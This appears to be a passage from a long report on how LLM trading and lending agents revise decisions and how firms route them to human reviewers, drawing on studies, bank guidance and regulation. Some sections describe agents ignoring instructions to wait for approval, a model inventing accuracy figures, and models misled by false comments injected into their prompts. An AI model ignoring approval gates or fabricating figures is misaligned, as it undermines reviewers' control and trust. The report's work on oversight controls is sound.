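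*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a more systematic repair that traces what depends on a faulty memory and rolls the agent back to before the fault. The bakery's software would need to record that the ratio came from the free cash, and that the interest rate and the overdraft offer came from the ratio. When someone corrects the free cash from 14,000 to 11,000, the software can recompute the ratio, the rate and the offer, discard the four approving notes, and start a new review from the accounts.

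## What happens when models revisit trades and loans

Most short-term moves in a share price contain almost no information about whether buying the share was sensible, so they are rarely a reason to reconsider. Suppose investors can expect a share to gain 8% a year, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 25%. Over a single trading day, the expected gain is about 0.03% and the standard deviation about 1.6%. If returns follow a bell curve, the share will fall on 49% of days even though buying it was a good decision. A model that reviews the purchase every evening should ignore nearly all of these falls.

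Acting on such reviews also costs money, because a trader pays fees and usually buys at a slightly higher price than it could sell for at the same moment. Traders count these costs in basis points, each of which is a hundredth of a percent. If turnover is the value of all purchases and sales divided by the value of the portfolio, then:

yearly cost ≈ 252 × daily turnover × cost per unit traded

A trading agent that replaces only one in ten equal-sized holdings each day sells 10% of its portfolio and buys another 10%. If trading costs 10 basis points of the amount traded, then over a year of about 252 trading days the agent pays 252 × 0.20 × 0.001, or about 5% of the portfolio. If noise in the model's judgment causes those replacements, the agent has to earn an extra 5% a year to make up for them.

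Trading results arrive within hours or days, so researchers can study repeated decisions without the long wait for a loan to be repaid. But an agent can lose money either by making bad initial decisions or by later changing good ones for the worse. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the same agent's results when it reviews its decisions more and less often, and few have done so.

### Six months of trading agents

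*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that their laboratory built and ran. In the first, 3,505 users put real cryptocurrency into accounts run by the model Qwen3-235B. For three weeks in February and March 2026, the software called the model about every five minutes to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trade cost 2.3% of the amount traded, so buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.5%. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit.

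The second fleet ran from June to August 2026, with roughly 100 agents active at a time and Qwen3.7-plus as the main model. Most agents traded simulated money at live prices. They bet on rising or falling prices through contracts that allow leverage, so a position can be larger than the money behind it. By late July, the fleet had lost $217,000, of which $148,000 came from bad trades and the rest, about a third, from fees.

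Neither fleet could predict whether prices would rise or fall. Over four days in August, the second fleet made money on 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Both groups typically held a position for about two hours, so the agents didn't lose money simply by closing positions sooner than people do. Positions the agents held for over a day did better than those they closed within an hour. But agents close positions for reasons that also affect returns, so this doesn't show that waiting longer would have helped.

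The settings around the model influenced results more than its reasoning did. Each step on a five-point risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average. Median leverage was five times the money put down in both calm and volatile markets, even though prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile sixth of cases as in the calmest sixth. The display also affected which assets agents chose. It listed the three assets with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the most trading. Agents chose the third-largest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-largest, which was not in the list of gainers.

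When a leveraged position loses too much, the exchange liquidates it, or closes it by force. Agents that followed recent price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. This suggests that frequent trading raises the risk of liquidation, although users who choose the highest setting may also give riskier instructions.

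Asking the model to check the risk again did not solve the problem. In 45% of new positions, the agents stated how far the price could move against them before liquidation, but chose the same position sizes. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of those positions, compared with 1.2% of the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations, since agents planning aggressive trades may have been more likely to state it.

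Barton and colleagues also measured how often models changed their choices when given the same market situation again. They replayed 280 recorded situations three times each at temperature 0.6 and removed the option to do nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its trade in 35% of situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. Requiring a trade probably made the choices less stable, because the models had to pick one even when none looked good.

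These changes didn't make the choices measurably worse, because the original choices were no better than chance. A model with no edge loses nothing on average by swapping one asset for another, apart from the fees, which it would pay on every swap in a live account.

### Exits fixed in advance

An agent can avoid most later reviews of a trade by setting the exit prices when it opens the trade. Suppose it buys at 100 euros and attaches instructions to sell if the price falls to 98 or rises to 104, which traders call a bracket. The exchange's software closes the position at whichever level is reached first. If the model re-evaluates the trade in the meantime, its conclusion no longer affects the trade.

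A bracket doesn't create an edge. If the price has no predictable direction and moves in small steps, the chance of reaching 104 before 98 is 2/6, or one third. The average result is then:

1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

After fees, the agent loses money. A bracket can help only if the agent's own exits are worse than this, or if the bracket prevents a liquidation.

In the second fleet, both seem to have been true. A bracket with a 2% stop and a 4% target improved the result by an average of 39 basis points per position, with an interval from 21 to 57. Barton and colleagues report that it beat every policy they measured that left the exit to the agent's judgment. But the agents would still have lost money under any of the 16 exit policies compared. The best lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, although its interval included zero.

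About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 liquidations, where the agent had usually held a losing position too long. The bracket helped there by forcing the agent out, not by stopping it from changing its mind. Without the liquidations, the improvement was 16.6 basis points (interval 2 to 31). This is better evidence that the agents timed their ordinary exits badly, though it doesn't show whether they sold too early or too late.

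A fixed exit also works only if the instruction reaches the exchange. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without that protection. Barton and colleagues recommend sending the purchase and the exit as a single order, so that the software can't carry out one without the other.

### Selling in a crash

The crypto fleets traded for only a few months, so they can't show how agents behave in a stock market crash. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three periods: the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and January to 11 November 2026. Each agent could hold up to ten of 56 large US companies and reviewed its portfolio after every fifth trading day. The software withheld headlines published after that day's close.

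When the market peaked on 19 February 2020, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in shares. At the low on 23 March they had 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. The market lost a third of its value in the crash, which alone would have reduced the 69% to about 60%. The agents therefore sold most of their shares during the fall and bought back late.

This looks like overreaction, but holding cash isn't always a mistake. In 2022, when the market lost 18.6%, all six models lost less than that on average because they held so few shares. The agents made their decisions on the same weekly schedule, so the test can't show whether they would have done better in 2020 with fewer reviews.

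A simple trend rule, which buys and sells according to averages of past prices, returned 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026. The highest average returns for any model in those years were 25.4% and 8.1%. Wang attributes the rule's success to holding winning shares for months. That is consistent with the agents revising their portfolios too often, but their lower returns could also have come from picking worse shares in the first place. In 2022 the rule lost 5.9%, and five of the six models did better.

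The news doesn't seem to have been the main reason the agents changed their minds. Wang removed the headlines from 18 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash and compared each with a matching run that had them. Returns differed by −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). The agents sold a share they held 31.4% of the time after a bad headline about it, and 31.2% of the time when Wang hid the headline. The price data in the prompt were apparently enough to trigger the sale.

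Wang also reports that the agents tended to sell too early, since the shares they sold beat the market by 0.32 percentage points over the next five trading days. Part of this may come from the choice of companies. All 56 are large today, so shares in any of them sold in 2020 were likely to do well afterwards. After 20 trading days, the shares the agents had sold were 0.94 points ahead of the market, and the shares they had bought were 1.01 points ahead.

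Written rules did change the agents' behaviour. When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 points on average. A rule to sell any stock that fell 8% below its purchase price made returns less volatile but didn't measurably improve them (the average change was −4.9 points, with an interval from −16.1 to +6.3). This rule may have been less useful than the crypto bracket because the accounts used no borrowed money, so there were no liquidations to prevent, and because the model had to apply the rule itself at its next weekly review.

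### Revising less often

*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing review frequency. Its trading agent, which used GPT-5-mini, chose a portfolio every day. A second call to the same model read the recent results and rewrote the agent's instructions. The study varied how often these rewrites happened and tested each schedule in January, April and September 2025.

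The table shows the average monthly return and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. A higher Sharpe ratio is better. The last two rows are averages calculated from the paper's monthly results.

| How often the instructions changed | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.16% | 1.92 |
| Every 3 days | 0.97% | 3.25 |
| Every 5 days | 1.78% | 3.67 |
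| Every 7 days | 1.54% | 3.50 |
| Never | 1.15% | 2.59 |
| No agent, equal holdings of all 15 stocks | 2.47% | 4.04 |

Rewriting the agent's instructions daily did worse than never rewriting them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the daily updates fitted the instructions to noise from single trading days, while waiting five days gave the model more evidence. This is consistent with the idea that re-evaluation on too little information does harm. But the test covers three months and one model, and repeated runs of the same month varied by about a percentage point, so the order of the three-, five- and seven-day schedules may be due to chance. The researchers also varied how often the agent revised its general instructions, not how often it re-evaluated a particular trade. On average, buying all 15 stocks and holding them beat every schedule.

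Kim and colleagues also measured turnover over six separate months with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents traded between 0.6 and 4.4 times the value of their portfolios per month. The most active one traded slightly more than 20% of its portfolio a day in April 2026, and a trading cost of 10 basis points reduced its return from 2.23% to 1.78%. Revising the instructions didn't necessarily increase trading. The agent whose instructions were rewritten every five days traded less in all six months than the one with the same tools and fixed instructions.

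A system can also skip reviews that are unlikely to change anything. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, built a system that picks ten stocks by recent price gains and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a view of the economy. That view can affect a score that determines which of four levels of cash the portfolio holds. The view is unlikely to matter if the score is far from the boundary between two levels, so the researchers tested a rule that calls the model only when a score calculated without it is close to a boundary. On 59 later dates, the rule selected 68% of the days but captured 98% of the changes that daily calls would have made to the portfolio.

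Many reviews therefore had little effect, and the others may not have been useful either. When the model could set the cash level directly, it recommended 5% on nearly every date, and a fixed 5% reserve gave about the same return. The system also has a reversal margin, since it buys only stocks ranked in the top ten but keeps them until they drop out of the top fifteen.

In the paper's most impressive result, the system's simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. Fixed fallback rules replaced the language models throughout that period, so the gain doesn't reflect the models' decisions. The account also fell 26.8% from its peak at one point, compared with 6.3% for the fund.

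### When frequent revision helps

Frequent revision can help when each review brings accurate information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset with a known true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Language models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. In each of 100 rounds, the models saw the current price and a signal of the true value, then decided again. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

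The researchers then added eight comments to every model's prompt in every round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction. Repeated review did not protect the models here, because the same false claim appeared in every round.

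Mistakes also do more damage when many models make them together. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each response that the gap between price and value didn't explain. These unexplained parts were correlated across models, so averaging over even an unlimited number of models would leave about half of a single model's variance, whereas independent parts would average out. The correlation was higher between more capable models. The first crypto fleet, in which every agent ran on the same model, is a real example of correlated trading. Within one hour, 1,544 of its 3,454 active accounts bought the same token.

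The simulation is much simpler than a real market, where no one displays the true value of an asset. But it suggests that the quality of new information matters more than the number of reviews.

### How far to trust a backtest

A backtest replays past prices and calculates what an agent would have earned. If it leaves out trading costs, changing one's mind looks free. In *When Agents Trade*, a live test that ran for two months in 2025, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) had agents choose once a day whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. They found that the software framework around the model affected results more than the choice of model, which agrees with the crypto record. But their formula for the daily return contains no trading costs:

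rₜ = wₜ × (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) / Pₜ₋₁

P is the price, and w is 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold. An agent that switched from 1 to −1 would trade twice the value of its position. With trading costs of 10 basis points, switching every day would cost 0.2% a day, or roughly 8% over two months, and the score would not include any of that cost.

Assumptions about how orders go through can change which trading strategy seems best. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) had five language-model strategies and seven conventional ones trade two assets on artificial price paths. Xue first assumed that every order went through at once and in full, then added a delay and other limits. In calm markets, the rankings under the two sets of assumptions had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, so about 91% of pairs of strategies kept the same order. In volatile markets, the correlation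 was 0.21, and about 60% of pairs kept the same order, little more than the 50% expected by chance.

All five language-model strategies rose in the rankings under the less ideal conditions. Xue points out that the limits blocked some costly trades, so the rise may not reflect better decisions. The uncertainty is also large, with overlapping intervals of 0.00 to 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.94. Each run had only 12 decisions, and the rankings agreed much more closely with ten assets instead of two. The result is a reason to repeat a backtest under several assumptions before choosing an agent.

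A replay can also use information that nobody had at the time. Wang tested a rule that bought a share after a headline about good results and bet against it after a headline about bad results. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when the software matched headlines to prices by date alone. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the software used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from headlines published after the market had closed.

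A model retains what it learned in training even when later headlines are hidden from it. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about how particular stocks moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. All six of Wang's models may retain information about 2020 and 2022, although Wang hid names and dates in many runs and found no sign that this information improved trading.

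Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A developer who compares daily and weekly reviews using one run of each could easily mistake chance for an effect of the schedule.

Even a careful reconstruction can differ greatly from what happened. When Jia and colleagues replayed their own system's decisions, the simulated return was 25.8 points higher than the account's over the same dates, partly because the replay filled orders that went unfilled in the account. The second crypto fleet's simulated accounts were also too favourable because they left out some costs and liquidated losing positions later than the real exchange would have.

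### Repeated decisions on loans

There is much less evidence on lending. There appears to be no public record of a model repeatedly deciding the same real loan applications, comparable to the six-month record of trades. The experiment with seven models as loan officers measured the effect of irrelevant details such as religion, not how decisions drift over a week of reviews, and the repeatability tests on financial tasks at temperature 0 didn't include a loan decision. Trading results can't fill this gap because prices change every moment, while a loan file may not change for days.

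A lender can measure repeatability on its own past files without waiting for anyone to repay. If a model approves a particular file with probability p, the chance that two independent runs disagree is:

2p(1 − p)

Two runs on the same file would disagree about 4% of the time for a clear case with p = 0.98, and 39% of the time for the borderline applicant whose score falls below the cutoff 27% of the time. An average over all files would hide this difference, so the lender should report borderline cases separately. The lender also needs many runs of each file. Even if a model approves the same file 20 times in a row, the true chance of a refusal could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

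Testing the effect of an irrelevant change also requires running the unchanged input more than once. Suppose 6% of decisions change when the lender puts the bank statements before the tax return instead of after it. If 4% change when the lender runs the identical file twice, the new order explains only about 2 percentage points. The form of the answer needs testing as well. Jia and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its market recommendation much more often when they asked for a shorter reply than when they repeated the same request.

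The bakery's lender could also apply the idea of a fixed exit. It could have the model review Monday's approval before Friday only if an event on its list of important new facts occurred, such as the landlord's notice. Otherwise, the approval would stand. If one did occur, the software could stop the payment until a person had looked at the file. But the rule would also leave a wrong approval in place, so the lender has to check the 14,000 euros against the bank records before it locks in the decision.

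## How financial decisions are sent to a human reviewer

A loan officer's review of the bakery's file helps only if the payment is actually held until the review is done and the officer sees enough of the file to find the problem.

### From the trigger to the record

Software first compares the model's proposed action with a list of escalation triggers, the conditions under which a decision must go to a person. One published design is SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a non-binding reference model. Singapore's central bank wrote the SAFR white paper with eight firms, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, and released it in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* explains that SAFR puts a checking engine between the agent and the systems it acts on. The engine can allow an action, allow it but flag it for later review, hold it until a person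 approves it, or refuse it. Under such a design, the engine would hold the bakery's payment because of the landlord's notice.

The agent must be unable to pay while the file waits. An instruction to wait for approval is weak protection, because the model may not follow it. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise firms to separate what an agent's system access allows from what it has authority to do, and to back up written instructions with technical barriers such as approval gates, which block an action until a person approves it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who keep the approval outside the agent and tie it to an exact amount, recipient and account. If the officer approves 40,000 euros and the agent then changes the amount to 45,000, the approval no longer applies.

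If the model keeps re-evaluating the file while the officer reads it, she may approve a decision that the model has since changed. The software should freeze the decision when it opens the case, and open a new case if another important fact arrives. A later, more confident assessment by the model shouldn't close the case, since a model's confidence can rise without new evidence.

The case also needs a deadline. According to SafeAI's *Approval Workflows*, the guide to a small open-source tool, the software denies an action by default if nobody approves it within an hour. That is sensible for an unexpected transfer to a stranger, but the bakery would be refused because the loan officers had a busy afternoon. A lender might instead pass an expired case to a second officer.

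The errors the officer can find depend largely on what she is shown. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the insurer's system for food-spoilage claims in Australia. One agent looks for signs of fraud, and another works out the payout. An audit agent then summarises all the agents' decisions for a person, who decides on the payment. The automated part takes less than five minutes. A summary saves the reviewer time, but it can repeat the agents' errors. The bakery's loan officer would need to see which trigger opened the case and the bank entries behind the 14,000 euros, as well as the model's note.

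The reviewer also needs more choices than "approve" and "refuse". If she suspects that 3,000 euros of the free cash was a one-off payment but can't tell from the file, she should ask for the bank's description of it. She might also approve a smaller loan, and the software should then recalculate the repayments and the ratio.

Finally, the software records what happened. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR's log contains the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, in a form that reveals tampering. JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* contains a fuller list of controls. The bank sent it as a letter in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The bank suggests recording who authorised an important action and under what authority, and looking for patterns in reviewers'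 approvals, changes and overrides. If an officer approves 300 files in a row, she may be rubber-stamping them, or the triggers may be sending her files with nothing wrong. The bank is still building the controls it describes, so the letter does not show how well they work. If a model reviews its own decisions, the log should also keep every earlier decision and the documents behind it, so that staff can tell whether the model changed a decision because of new information or at random.

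### Before, during and after the action

An approval gate is only one way to involve a person. The designs differ most in what happens if nobody responds.

| Design | When a person can step in | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the action | The action doesn't happen |
| Delay | During a fixed waiting time | The action goes ahead |
| Automatic limit | After software has halted the activity | The activity stays halted |
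| Sampling | After the action | The action stands |
| Appeal | After the customer objects | The decision stands |

The bakery's wait from Monday to Friday is a delay, because the money goes out unless someone intervenes. Suppose loan officers recognise 60% of the errors in the files they read, but read only 30% of files before the money goes out. The delay then stops 18% of errors. A gate, which holds the money until an officer approves the file, would stop 60% if applied to every file, but take more than three times as much of the officers' time.

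Automatic limits react faster than people and can respond to a pattern that no single decision reveals. When 1,544 accounts in the first crypto fleet bought the same token within an hour, each purchase could have looked normal, so only a limit on the fleet's combined purchases would have reacted. In its letter, JPMorgan Chase recommends controls for situations where an agent keeps retrying or where continuing could compound its errors. A lender could halt all automatic reviews if the share of decisions reversed in a day jumped from 4% to 12%, perhaps after a model update. In May 2026, Fiserv, which supplies technology to banks and payment firms, launched agentOS, a system with "kill switches" for shutting agents down. PYMNTS reported in August that two institutions were running a test version. Halting an agent doesn't correct what it has already done, so someone still has to review its earlier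 decisions.

In sampling, people check a random selection of completed decisions. This comes too late for the affected customer unless the lender can reverse the decision, but it shows how often the system is wrong. A small sample may contain no errors even when the system makes them. If 2% of decisions are wrong and the checkers recognise every error, they have a 36% chance of finding none in a sample of 50 and a 5% chance in a sample of 150. If they recognise only 60% of errors, they need about 250 files to reach the same 5% chance of finding none.

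The sample should include refusals, which are harder to judge from what happens later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a bank may discover a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase go through. A lender also never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Checkers can avoid this problem by comparing each refusal with the lender's rule and the applicant's true accounts.

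Appeals bring in someone who knows the facts, but customers only complain about errors that hurt them. If the lender wrongly approves the bakery's loan, the bakery has no reason to object. An applicant also can't challenge a reversal that the lender never mentions. Allianz combines several of these designs. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and that customers could always reach a person. For the Australian claims, it emphasizes human oversight of potential rejections, the decisions most likely to leave a customer worse off.

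### When a review is worth its cost

A review before the action is worthwhile on average if:

error probability × loss × share of errors caught > cost of review

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose a bank's system is wrong about 2% of payments of a certain kind, a wrong payment loses $5,000, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. A review is then worth 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.60, or $60, which justifies a cost of $25. If a wrong payment loses only $500, the review is worth $6, which is less than it costs. The review breaks even when a wrong payment loses about $2,080.

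The loss should include only what the review can prevent. If the bank can usually recover 80% of a mistaken $5,000 payment, the preventable loss is $1,000 and the review is worth only $12. It should also include harm to the customer. A lender that wrongly refuses the bakery loses some interest, while the bakery cannot buy its oven and loses the sales it would have brought. If the lender counts only its own loss, it will review too few refusals.

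The share of errors caught matters as much as the size of the loss. If reviewers see only the model's summary and catch 5% of the errors instead of 60%, the value of the review falls from $60 to $5. Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions, as models do. If they reverse 1% of the correct payments, at a cost of $1,000 each, the value of the review falls from $60 to about $50.

By this rule, even Allianz's food-spoilage claims, 95% of which are for no more than 500 Australian dollars, could justify a brief human review. With the same 2% and 60%, reviewing a 500-dollar claim is worth 6 dollars, which wouldn't pay for an investigation but could pay for two minutes reading a summary. A firm may also want a person to be accountable for every payment, whether or not the review saves money.

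### Choosing the triggers

Nobody knows the exact error probability or loss for a single case, so triggers use facts that are easier to observe. One is the payment amount, which is a rough measure of the possible loss. Software can read it from the payment order without relying on the model, which makes this trigger simple and dependable. But ten payments of $900 are each below a $1,000 limit, so the software should also add up payments to the same recipient. A large amount also doesn't mean the decision is likely to be wrong.

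An error can be hard to correct when a decision is irreversible or affects a customer. In its letter, JPMorgan Chase lists reversibility and external impact among the factors that should determine when an agent stops and asks, and suggests that some actions may need approval from two people. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests human judgment for a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, but argues that assembling documents may not need it.

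Other triggers are based on an estimated chance of error. The most obvious is low confidence, but it is only as reliable as the model's calibration. Another is disagreement between independent runs, which doesn't require the model to report its confidence. For the borderline applicant whom a single run refuses 27% of the time, five independent runs will disagree 79% of the time. For a clear case that the model approves 98% of the time, they will disagree 10% of the time.

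A trigger that requires the decision to change at least twice over the same five runs is more selective, picking out 55% of the borderline cases and 6% of the clear ones. It costs nothing extra if the lender already runs daily reviews, but it may take several days to react. If each run includes the model's earlier decisions, the model tends to repeat them, which can hide how uncertain the case is.

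Neither trigger would catch the bakery's insurance payment if every run counted it as ordinary income. A simple rule could catch it, such as sending a file to a person when a single deposit exceeds 10% of the year's free cash. The 3,000-euro payment is 21% of the bakery's 14,000 euros in free cash. The software applying this rule has to read deposits from the bank's data rather than the model's notes.

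### When the model decides whether to ask

A lender could instead let the model choose which decisions to send to a human reviewer. The model might detect problems that no written rule covers, such as accounts in the name of a different company. But to choose well, it has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and if it misjudges its own answer, that misjudgment will also affect whether it sends the decision for review.

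DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this choice with eight models on five kinds of decision, including loan approvals. If a model knows its true probability of being right, it should ask for help when that probability is below:

1 − cost of review / cost of an error

This is the lender's selection rule for a reviewer who catches every error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold for acting alone is 75% confidence. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. Acting alone then costs on average 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 times the price of a review, so the decision should go to the reviewer. But if the model's confidence is 21 percentage points too high, as Gemma's was when it could see its own answer, its confidence is 81% and it acts alone.

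In the experiment, each model made a prediction, saw that prediction again, and chose whether to act on it or send it to a person. The prompts usually stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would send its prediction to a person half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so on the fitted line the model would send its predictions to a person more than half the time even if it were always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

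The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figures and inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked for help. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of online comments. The test counted a loan decision as correct if it matched the one people had made, so it measured agreement with past lending, not whether the loans were sound.

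Better instructions helped some models decide when to ask for review. When the prompt stated that errors cost four times as much as reviews and GPT-5-mini had more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62% to 79% with both changes, but hardly at all with either one alone. After further training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time. However, the training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own reliability, so when the researchers removed the accuracy given in the test prompts, it invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

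*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, for a junior AI agent that can hand over a task partway through. It proves that the extra loss from asking at the wrong time has a limit, which depends on how badly calibrated the agent is. It argues that improving calibration helps more than refining the rule for when to ask.

This is why a lender should use fixed triggers as well as the model's judgment. The model can send additional files to a person, but it shouldn't be able to remove a file from review once a fixed trigger has selected it. Even if the model is confident about the bakery's cash flow, the file still goes to the loan officer because of the large deposit.

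### Selective prediction

In machine learning, selective prediction means that a system decides only the cases where it is confident enough and passes on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers both coverage and the error rate on the cases the system decides.

Suppose the lender's system would get 100 of 1,000 files wrong if it decided them all. The table shows what might happen when it sends the files it is least confident about to a human reviewer.

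| Files the system decides | Wrong decisions among them | Error rate | Files sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 850 | 42 | 4.9% | 150 |
| 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 |

The first 150 files sent to reviewers contain 58 errors, while the next 250 contain 30. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors and each review costs $25, each error caught costs about $108 in the first group and $347 in the second. The lender should send the second group for review only if a typical error there costs more than $347.

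The falling error rate in the table also understates the total, because it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. When 400 files are sent to people, 12 errors remain in the automatic decisions and about 35 in the reviewed ones. The error rate for the whole process is therefore 4.7%, compared with 2.0% for the automatic decisions alone.

All of this depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 150 files would contain about 15 errors, and the error rate among the system's own decisions would stay at 10%. If the model confidently misreads a file, as it did with the bakery's, no realistic threshold would send that file to a reviewer.

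Selective prediction also ignores how good the reviewers are. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) describe an alternative called learning to defer, which sends a case to a person only if the person is more likely than the model to get it right. A file that is hard for the model to judge may be just as hard for a loan officer, and then sending it to her gains little.

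### More cases than reviewers

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 files a day, the triggers select 150 for review, and its officers can read 100. The backlog grows by 50 files a day and reaches 500 after ten working days. A new case then waits a week, so the bakery's Friday payout passes before an officer reads its file.

Telling the officers to hurry can make them catch fewer errors. If they read all 150 files but catch only 30% of the errors in each, they find about 17 of the 58. If they carefully read 100 of those files, chosen at random, they find about 23. The lender can do better still by choosing the files where review saves the most money per minute. If officers catch 60% of errors, reviewing a $1,000 payment with a 10% chance of error saves $60 on average, and reviewing a $10,000 payment with a 2% chance saves $120. But if the first review takes five minutes and the second takes half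 an hour, the first saves $12 a minute and the second $4.

A fraud team can also account for its review capacity from the start. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) fixes the share of transactions that people can review, then trains the model to find as much fraud as possible within that share. The usual method trains the model first and adjusts the threshold afterwards.

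With several reviewers, the lender must also decide who gets which case. If one analyst is better than the others at every kind of case but can't take them all, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* recommends giving her the hardest, where her colleagues are most likely to fail. Alves and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system that estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to be right about a case, then assigns all the cases together within each analyst's workload limit. In simulated fraud reviews with nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The analysts were computer-generated because large public datasets of real reviewers' decisions are scarce. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-alert dataset with 50 analysts, uses synthetic reviewers for the same reason. Real analysts get tired, and their performance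 varies from week to week, so the gain in practice could be quite different.

Hiring more reviewers may be expensive. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which Pan cites, reports that human oversight took 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, and that the tokens a model processes "frequently" make up another 20 to 25%. These shares exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, and McKinsey says token costs are much higher for tasks such as writing code. McKinsey gives no sample size or method, so the oversight figure is best read as an estimate for one kind of work. If it is roughly right, halving the cost of oversight would save about 36% of that agent's variable costs, compared with about 11% for halving the cost of tokens. McKinsey expects people to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs when the agents open customers' bank accounts.

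Repeated re-evaluation can also use up reviewers' time. If a model refers a file with no problems to a human reviewer 10% of the time, and its referrals are independent from one day to the next, five daily evaluations give that file a 41% chance of reaching a reviewer. Re-evaluating only files with important new facts would avoid most of those referrals.

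## What financial regulators ask of human review

No general rule in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a person to approve a loan each time a model changes its assessment. Legislators wrote the main laws with a single decision, trading order or model in mind, and supervisors have only recently published guidance on agents. A lender that breaks a law can face a fine or a claim for compensation. Guidance creates no new legal duty, but a supervisor may refer to it when judging whether a firm has met its existing duties.

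The bakery's rights depend partly on its legal form. EU data protection law protects individuals, so it covers a decision about a baker who borrows in her own name. If her company borrows the 40,000 euros instead, the law's rules on automated decisions generally don't apply.

### When a loan decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if the contract makes this necessary, if a law permits it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention,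 give their view and contest the result. This human review works like an appeal, since a person gets involved only after the decision and only if the applicant asks.

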